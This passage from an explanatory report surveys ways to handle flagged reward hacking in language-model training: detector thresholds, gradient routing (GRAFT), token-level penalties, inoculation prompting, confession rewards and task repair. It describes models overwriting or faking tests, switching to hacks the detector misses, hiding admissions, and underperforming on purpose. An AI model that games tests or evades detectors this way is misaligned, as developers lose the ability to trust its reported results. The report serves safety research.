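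How far the standard of evidence should be above the one that maximises *J* depends on the cost of punishment relative to the harm from crime. The best standard is well above it when punishment is expensive and the crime is minor, and close to it when the crime is grave or punishment is cheap. But in Rizzolli and Saraceno's model, no amount of harm justifies accepting weaker evidence than the *J*-maximising standard requires, because that would produce both more crime and more punishment.

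Kaplow is less sure that costly punishment favours demanding more evidence. A higher standard makes each conviction less likely, but it also encourages both harmful and useful acts, so more people may end up in court. The total number of punishments, and even of wrongful ones, could rise. This matters less in AI training, because the developer decides how many attempts the model makes, and a more lenient threshold doesn't add any. A more lenient threshold can still increase the share of attempts that are hacks, especially if the developer sets it far from the point where *J* is highest.

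Mungan, Obidzinski and Oytana (2020), in *Accuracy and Preferences for Legal Error*, also find that the best policy for society convicts fewer people than the one that maximises deterrence. They warn that although more accurate evidence makes it possible to reduce both kinds of error, a government that adjusts its procedures at the same time may reduce one and increase the other. Likewise, a developer who switches to a more accurate judge and chooses a new threshold should measure both error rates again, because the false-positive rate may have gone up.

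### Strictness against leniency

The main argument for strictness is that hacking can lead to much worse behaviour, as it did with Anthropic's Hacker-Opus. Missed hacks are also harder to spot than a falling solve rate. They look like successes in the training data, so a developer may not notice the problem until hacking has spread.

These dangers are a good reason to make sure that a model gains nothing by hacking, but they don't by themselves justify the strict setting, which has a lower *J* than the medium one. The Hacker-Opus result concerns a model that learned to hack across many environments, so it doesn't show that one missed hack in 10,000 attempts is 74 times as bad as one wrongful penalty.

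A better argument for strictness is that detectors miss some kinds of hack more often than others. Suppose 85% of hacks overwrite the tests and the other 15% use a subtler trick. The medium setting catches every obvious hack and none of the subtle ones. Its average *J* is 0.80, but for the subtle trick *J* is −0.05, since the detector flags honest work more often than it flags the trick. No penalty deters that trick, and the model will learn to prefer it. The strict setting catches ten percentage points more of all hacks. If those are all subtle ones, it catches two thirds of the subtle hacks, which raises *J* for the trick to 0.47. The strict setting would then be better, even though its average *J* is lower. This may be one reason Wong and colleagues found that stricter thresholds worked better and advised developers to accept more false positives.

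The developer should look at the detection rate for the hack that the detector catches least often, as well as the average rate across hacks. The developer should also look at which honest method the detector flags most often, because consistent false positives can train the model to stop using that method.

The clearest argument for leniency is that penalties can make models lose skills. The loss can be severe, as when Jiang and colleagues' models almost stopped submitting code under the self-report probe. It is easiest to justify when the skill is easy to restore or matters little to users, and hardest when users need the flagged work, such as repairing a faulty test.

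Penalties can also discourage candour. Suppose two honest programs contain the same table of precomputed values, but only one has a comment saying that the values are precomputed. If the detector flags 60% of programs with such a comment and 20% of those without, adding the comment lowers the model's reward by 0.4 times the penalty on average, so the model will learn to leave it out. Similarly, if the detector catches hacks that the model openly describes more often than those it hides, training favours hidden hacks, which are also harder for people to find.

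A more lenient threshold doesn't necessarily solve this, because it might flag no programs without a comment and still flag many with one. A stricter threshold could reduce the extra penalty for candour by flagging both versions almost equally often, but only by wrongly penalising many programs. A heavier penalty always makes the problem worse, because it multiplies the difference between the two flag rates. The more direct remedy is to keep the model's explanations out of the judge's input, as Reflection did with Beam's written reasoning, and to test the detector on pairs of attempts that differ only in the admissions they contain.

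## Responses milder than a full penalty

When an attempt is flagged, the developer can let the model keep the reward but control where it stores what it learns, penalise only the suspicious passage, or change the instructions that accompany the attempt. The developer can also reward the model for admitting a shortcut, or treat the flag as a sign that the task needs repair.

### Confining the update

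Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, let the model learn from flagged attempts but store the result in a part that they later delete. They call the method GRAFT, and it works as follows:

1. The developer freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new neurons to every layer. One set is permanent and the other is removable.
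2. With both sets switched on, the model makes a group of attempts. Every attempt keeps the reward it earned.
3. A detector flags suspicious attempts.
4. The algorithm calculates advantages as in GRPO, but compares each reward with the average of the unflagged attempts only.
5. An unflagged attempt updates both sets. A flagged attempt updates only the removable set, at twice the usual strength.
6. Alongside this, the model practises with only the permanent set switched on, usually on other tasks that have no loophole.
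7. After training, the developer deletes the removable set.

The doubling in step 5 makes up for the missing update to the permanent set, so the model gains nothing by evading the detector. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged behaviour less than unflagged behaviour, and the flag would act as a mild penalty.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Countdown-Code, an arithmetic game in which a model can edit both the puzzle and its test. Their detector recognised only one kind of hack, replacing the test with one that always passes. When they penalised flagged attempts, Qwen3-8B stopped using that hack and instead, in about 26% of attempts, removed the check against using a number twice. The detector missed this second hack, so a developer relying on it would have seen no hacking.

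With GRAFT, the model used the always-passing test in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the team deleted the removable set, the model hacked in 1.6% of attempts, down from 4.7% before training. It also solved 16 to 19 percentage points more puzzles than before, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The other hacks never spread, probably because the detected one still earned full reward and switching to another would have gained the model little.

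The team also trained a tiny model on six toy tasks. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned a small bonus for using words such as "actually" and "indeed". The detector didn't recognise "indeed", so under a penalty the model learned to say it all the time. GRAFT avoided this kind of evasion in all six tasks. The model hacked less with GRAFT than with the penalty, even when the detector flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could recognise, though it often did worse at the task itself.

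In a third test, Qwen3-32B learned from worked examples of long coding tasks, half of which contained hacks. The team labelled a fifth of those hacks. When a prompt later told the model to cheat, the version trained with GRAFT never cheated on 99 new tasks, while the original model cheated on about 30% of them. Without that prompt, GRAFT had no clear advantage over several simpler methods. The team did only one training run for each method.

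The detectors in these experiments flagged only real hacks, so the results don't show what happens to honest attempts that end up in the removable set by mistake, but the arithmetic is encouraging. In the earlier group of eight honest attempts, where the detector wrongly flagged one of three correct solutions, a penalty gave that solution an advantage of −0.58. Under GRAFT it gets +1.48, the same as the other two. The update makes the solution more likely only through the removable set, so deleting that set removes the increase. The developer loses one good example, as with screening, but the model doesn't learn to avoid the method.

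The loss could still be larger than with screening. Once the removable set has learned an honest method, the model already succeeds with it during training, so later unflagged successes teach the permanent set less. Ward and colleagues suggest that this mechanism helps keep undetected hacks out of the permanent set, and it should help keep honest skills out in the same way. Early in training, when almost every flag is a mistake, the removable set would learn mainly from honest work.

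Deleting the removable set loses some honest skill even without false positives, because unflagged attempts update both sets. In four variations on two other coding benchmarks, the deletion lowered performance by 3 to 7 percentage points. In the toy tasks, the team also penalised flagged attempts during the practice in step 6, which made up a fifth of all attempts. A false positive there would penalise an honest attempt, just as it would under an ordinary penalty.

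GRAFT can also fail to remove hacking. In a toy addition task, when the team swapped which hacks the detector could and couldn't recognise, the finished model hacked about 60% of the time.

### Blaming the passage

GRPO applies a penalty to a whole attempt, but a detector that scores every token lets trainers direct the penalty at the suspicious lines. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried this in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They trained gpt-oss-20b on programming problems with three known loopholes, such as returning an object that counts as equal to everything. The instructions described the loopholes and prohibited their use.

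Their detector reads the model's activations and gives each token a score from 0 to 1. They trained it on text that another model wrote. Some examples showed a model considering an exploit and then solving the problem honestly, which trained the detector to distinguish mentioning a loophole from using it.

Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, each token's reward depended on these rules:

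- A token that scored above 0.5 received −4.
- Any other token received +4 if the attempt passed the tests, unless at least 20 tokens in the attempt scored above 0.7.
- All remaining tokens received 0.

The algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward. Suppose that average is 2, and an honest solution passes the tests but ten of its tokens wrongly score 0.6. Those ten tokens get an advantage of −6 and the rest of the solution gets +2, so the model still learns from most of it. If 20 tokens wrongly score above 0.7 instead, the rest of the solution gets −2, and the update discourages all of it.

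Over 720 training steps, hacking stayed near zero in all three runs, and the models solved more new problems honestly than models trained without the detector. A simple linear probe, used in the same way, did about as well. Narrowing the penalty doesn't help much when the detector flags passages everywhere. A third detector also flagged ordinary text, and the team stopped its run after 90 steps because the reward had fallen to zero.

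The main detector was much more accurate. In a test before this training, its 20-token rule caught all 278 hacking responses and flagged 14 of 275 others, about 5%. A language-model judge also found passages related to hacking in ten of those 14. In one of those ten, the model settled on an exploit, but the response ended before it wrote any code.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu didn't compare their method with using the same detector to penalise the whole attempt, so their results don't show that narrowing the penalty preserved any honest skill. Their penalty also applies to the model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to disguise its intentions. After training, the detector still recognised nearly all of the old hacking responses, which is somewhat reassuring.

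A more direct penalty usually failed. The team added the detector's score to the quantity that training minimises, leaving the rewards unchanged. The algorithm could then calculate which parameter changes would lower the score, whether or not they stopped the hacking. With the main detector, hacking stayed low for about 300 steps but then returned in all three runs. A version with a different final layer failed in one of three runs, and two simpler detectors failed in all six of theirs.

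By the end of training, none of these detectors flagged any of the known hacks at its original threshold, even in the two runs where hacking had stayed low. The main detector still almost always scored hacking tokens higher than honest ones. Training had pushed the scores below the threshold without erasing this difference, so a new threshold might have let the detector flag hacks again.

### Changing the instructions

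In inoculation prompting, developers give the model permission to hack during training and withdraw it afterwards. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces one such prompt, which includes the sentence "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explains that this helps the developers find faulty tasks. A model that hacks is then following instructions, so it should learn to hack only when asked. Recontextualization, as Ward and colleagues describe it, applies the same idea, but the model makes its attempts under the ordinary prompt and the developers add the permission only when updating the model.

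Neither method needs a detector in its basic form, so no honest attempt loses its reward to a false positive. But the model also learns its honest solutions under an unusual prompt and may use them less readily without it.

The best evidence for inoculation prompting comes from Anthropic. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found it reduced the misbehaviour that spreads from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in the company's own training environments, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. That figure does not measure how much honest skill the model kept.

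Inoculation had mixed results on Countdown-Code. Khalifa and colleagues found that it nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the inoculation prompt. But the model solved fewer puzzles honestly early in training and only partly recovered, so penalties that never fell on correct answers worked better. In Ward and colleagues' version, inoculation did as well as GRAFT when only half the prompts allowed hacking, but when all of them did, the model hacked more and learned less than with GRAFT.

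The permission can also become a trigger for misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* reports that a model may behave well under ordinary prompts but misbehave under ones that resemble the training prompt. It attributes Anthropic's better result partly to training the model on its own attempts under the same prompt that produced them. When MacDiarmid's team instead rewrote the prompts afterwards and fine-tuned a model on the edited records, misalignment remained, especially in tests of agents. This result is a reason for caution about recontextualization, which also changes the prompt afterwards, though during reinforcement learning.

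*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to an earlier stage of training and used an invented word to mark a quarantined setting. Every reminder of that setting the researchers tried made the model behave worse, and even prompts that negated the original instruction often did.

Researchers have tried other ways to change the context. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a removable module and reports substantially fewer accidental triggers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples with the kind of evaluation behind the feedback, so the model can learn how weak and strict oversight differ. Its evidence is two deliberately small experiments. *Shallow Beliefs* found that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents did not protect it against the misalignment that follows from reward hacking.

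A detector becomes useful if the developer wants to inoculate only suspicious examples. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tested this with six pairs of wanted and unwanted habits, such as answering in French and writing in capitals. Most training examples showed both habits. The team paired those examples with a prompt that requested the unwanted habit, and paired the clean examples, which lacked it, with varied ordinary prompts. Clean examples made up only 5% of the data, but the team repeated them until they made up a quarter of the examples used in training. The resulting models showed less of the unwanted habit and kept more of the wanted one than models trained with the inoculation prompt on every example.

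The team then introduced labelling errors on purpose. Treating mixed examples as clean made the unwanted habit much more common under ordinary prompts, while treating clean examples as mixed (the equivalent of false positives) had little effect on it. Even when half of the inoculated examples were actually clean, the models kept most of the wanted habit. This is the most direct evidence that false positives can do little harm when the response is milder, and it favours a strict detector.

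These models learned from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't know which attempts are suspicious until the model has made them, so the selective version would have to insert the permission afterwards, as recontextualization does. It is unclear whether false positives would do as little harm in reinforcement learning.

### Credit for candour

Penalties favour hidden hacks when the detector catches admitted ones more often. If it catches 60% of hidden hacks and all admitted ones, then under the standard LeetCode penalty of 3.0, admitting a hack raises the average penalty from 1.8 to 3.0.

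The law has the same problem with offenders who might turn themselves in. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed fining those who do slightly less than they would pay on average if they stayed silent. This gives offenders a reason to come forward, deters crime almost as well as before, and lets the authorities spend less on finding offenders.

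In the example, the reduced penalty would be just under 1.8. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, honest work loses 0.3 on average, so an honest model has no reason to confess to a hack it didn't commit. In general, the reduced penalty *R* has to satisfy

*fS* < *R* < *tS*

where *S* is the full penalty and *t* is the catch rate for silent hacks. Such a penalty exists whenever the detector is better than chance. A penalty near the top of the range deters best.

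Leniency for admitted hacks doesn't help honest attempts, which still lose 0.3 on average. The developer has to keep penalising flagged attempts without an admission, because otherwise hacks that the model doesn't admit to would go unpenalised.

#### Confessions

OpenAI removed the penalty for admissions completely in an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). After the model had answered, OpenAI asked it for a report listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it had followed them, and anything it was unsure about. A separate scoring model rewarded the report only for honesty, and that score never affected the reward for the answer.

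Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare rewarding confessions to a tip line where people can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep what they stole. They argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling its grader, so hacking earns more reward on average. Even if the model could also fool the confession grader half the time, confessing honestly would earn more on average as long as that grader accepted honest confessions more than half the time. The grader usually should accept them, because the model only has to point to the trick it used.

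In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The task required sentences of exact lengths, and the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. As training continued, the grader became less accurate at judging the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

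Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so if the model broke instructions in half the cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations. Most of these failures came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed, so unclear rules are a problem here too. In a test of deliberate underperformance, confessions became less complete after training. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a stated threshold.

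A false confession lowers only the model's confession reward, so honest solutions and hacks both keep their full value. Barak and colleagues say that confessions report misbehaviour but don't prevent it, and that a model might not mention problems nobody thought to ask about. If the developer used confessions to penalise the answers, the model would lose its incentive to confess. It is safer to use them to find faulty tasks or to check a detector's error rates.

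Confession training also changes the parameters that the model uses for ordinary work, so it could affect performance. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a separate module that is switched off while the main model works.

#### Reporting a hackable task

A developer could also let the model report a loophole instead of using it, and reward a correct report slightly more than passing the tests, perhaps 110% as much. But the model might then report every hard task as faulty.

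One safeguard is to require a model that reports a loophole to prove it exists. The model explains the loophole and submits two nearly identical answers that both deserve to fail, one with the hack and one without. The proof succeeds if only the answer with the hack passes. Several judges examine the report, a person confirms it, and the developer repairs or withdraws the task. If the proof fails, a second model trained to hack can try the same trick. The developer can also mix in tasks known to be secure, where any report is suspect, and tasks with a planted loophole, where a model gets a severe penalty for using the loophole instead of reporting it.

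A mild way to handle a rejected report is to make no update and give the model the same task again without the option to report. This avoids punishing honest mistakes but leaves a small incentive to file false reports in the hope that the judges accept them. Suppose a solved task earns 1 and an accepted report earns 1.1. If the model solves 5% of a set of hard, sound tasks and the judges wrongly accept 2% of false reports, working normally earns 0.05 on average. Reporting every task first earns 0.02 × 1.1 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 0.07. A penalty slightly above 0.02 for each rejected report would remove the advantage, but the model would also receive this small penalty when the judges wrongly reject a correct report.

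This design has another drawback, because it trains the model to look for loopholes. Nobody appears to have tested the complete version in training.

### Repairing the task

Repairs can prevent hacks and false positives at the same time, as when restoring the original tests before grading makes edits to them harmless.

Closing the loopholes in only some tasks may help a great deal. In one variant of Countdown-Code, Ward and colleagues did this for half the prompts and told the model which parts it couldn't change. The model then learned to solve roughly the same share of puzzles under every training method they compared, including penalties, because it could still learn to do the arithmetic honestly on the protected half.

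Repairing only part of a task is less reliable. Khalifa and colleagues recommend making the tests read-only, but Qwen2.5-3B never edited the test file. In every hack, it changed the target number in the solution file to one it could reach, so the developer would have to lock the numbers as well.

Clearer rules alone aren't enough to stop reward hacking either. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on puzzles, such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, with loopholes built in. The models still sometimes hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it.

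Developers can also remove hacks from the worked examples that a model learns from before reinforcement learning. Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without worked examples learned to hack. Filtering requires a reliable check of each answer, but only once, whereas a penalty requires a check on every attempt. If the filter removes an honest example by mistake, the model loses only that example.

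Repairing tasks mainly takes skilled labour. If a careful review takes half an hour, 10,000 tasks take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Reviewers can use flags to decide where to start. If most flags come from 200 tasks, reviewing those takes 100 hours. A false positive then wastes half an hour of a reviewer's time, but the honest solution keeps its reward.

Reviewers will always miss some loopholes, and no set of tests fully defines a good biography or sound medical advice. Discarding every doubtful task would also remove many of the hardest ones. Some skills can only be taught if a loophole stays open. For example, a model can't learn to repair broken tests if it isn't allowed to edit them.

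The table compares these responses. The costs assume that the developer uses each one on its own.

| Response | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a missed hack | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confining the update (GRAFT) | The finished model loses the lesson, and perhaps some related skill | The hack earns full reward and can reach the permanent part, though it often didn't in tests | Moderate for suppressing hacks; none for false positives |
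| Penalising the passage | Small if few tokens are flagged; otherwise the whole solution suffers | The hack earns full reward | Three successful runs with each of two detectors, one collapse with a third; no comparison with a whole-attempt penalty |
| Inoculation prompting for every attempt | No detector, but all honest work is learned under an unusual prompt | Hacks earn full reward, and similar prompts may trigger misbehaviour later | Strong result at Anthropic; mixed results elsewhere |
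| Inoculating only suspicious examples | Little measured harm | The unwanted habit spreads to ordinary prompts | Six experiments with worked examples; none with reinforcement learning |
| Smaller penalty for admitted hacks | The full penalty, as before | The hack earns full reward | Economic theory only |
| Rewarding confessions | None for the answer's reward | The hack keeps its reward even if the model confesses | Small-scale tests at OpenAI |
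| Rewarding reports of faulty tasks | A rejected correct report costs a retry or a small penalty | The hack earns full reward, and accepted false reports teach the model to avoid hard tasks | Untested as a complete design |
| Repairing the task | Some of a reviewer's time, or the loss of a sound task | The hack earns full reward until someone finds the loophole | Good where the loophole is known; limited by cost and by unknown loopholes |
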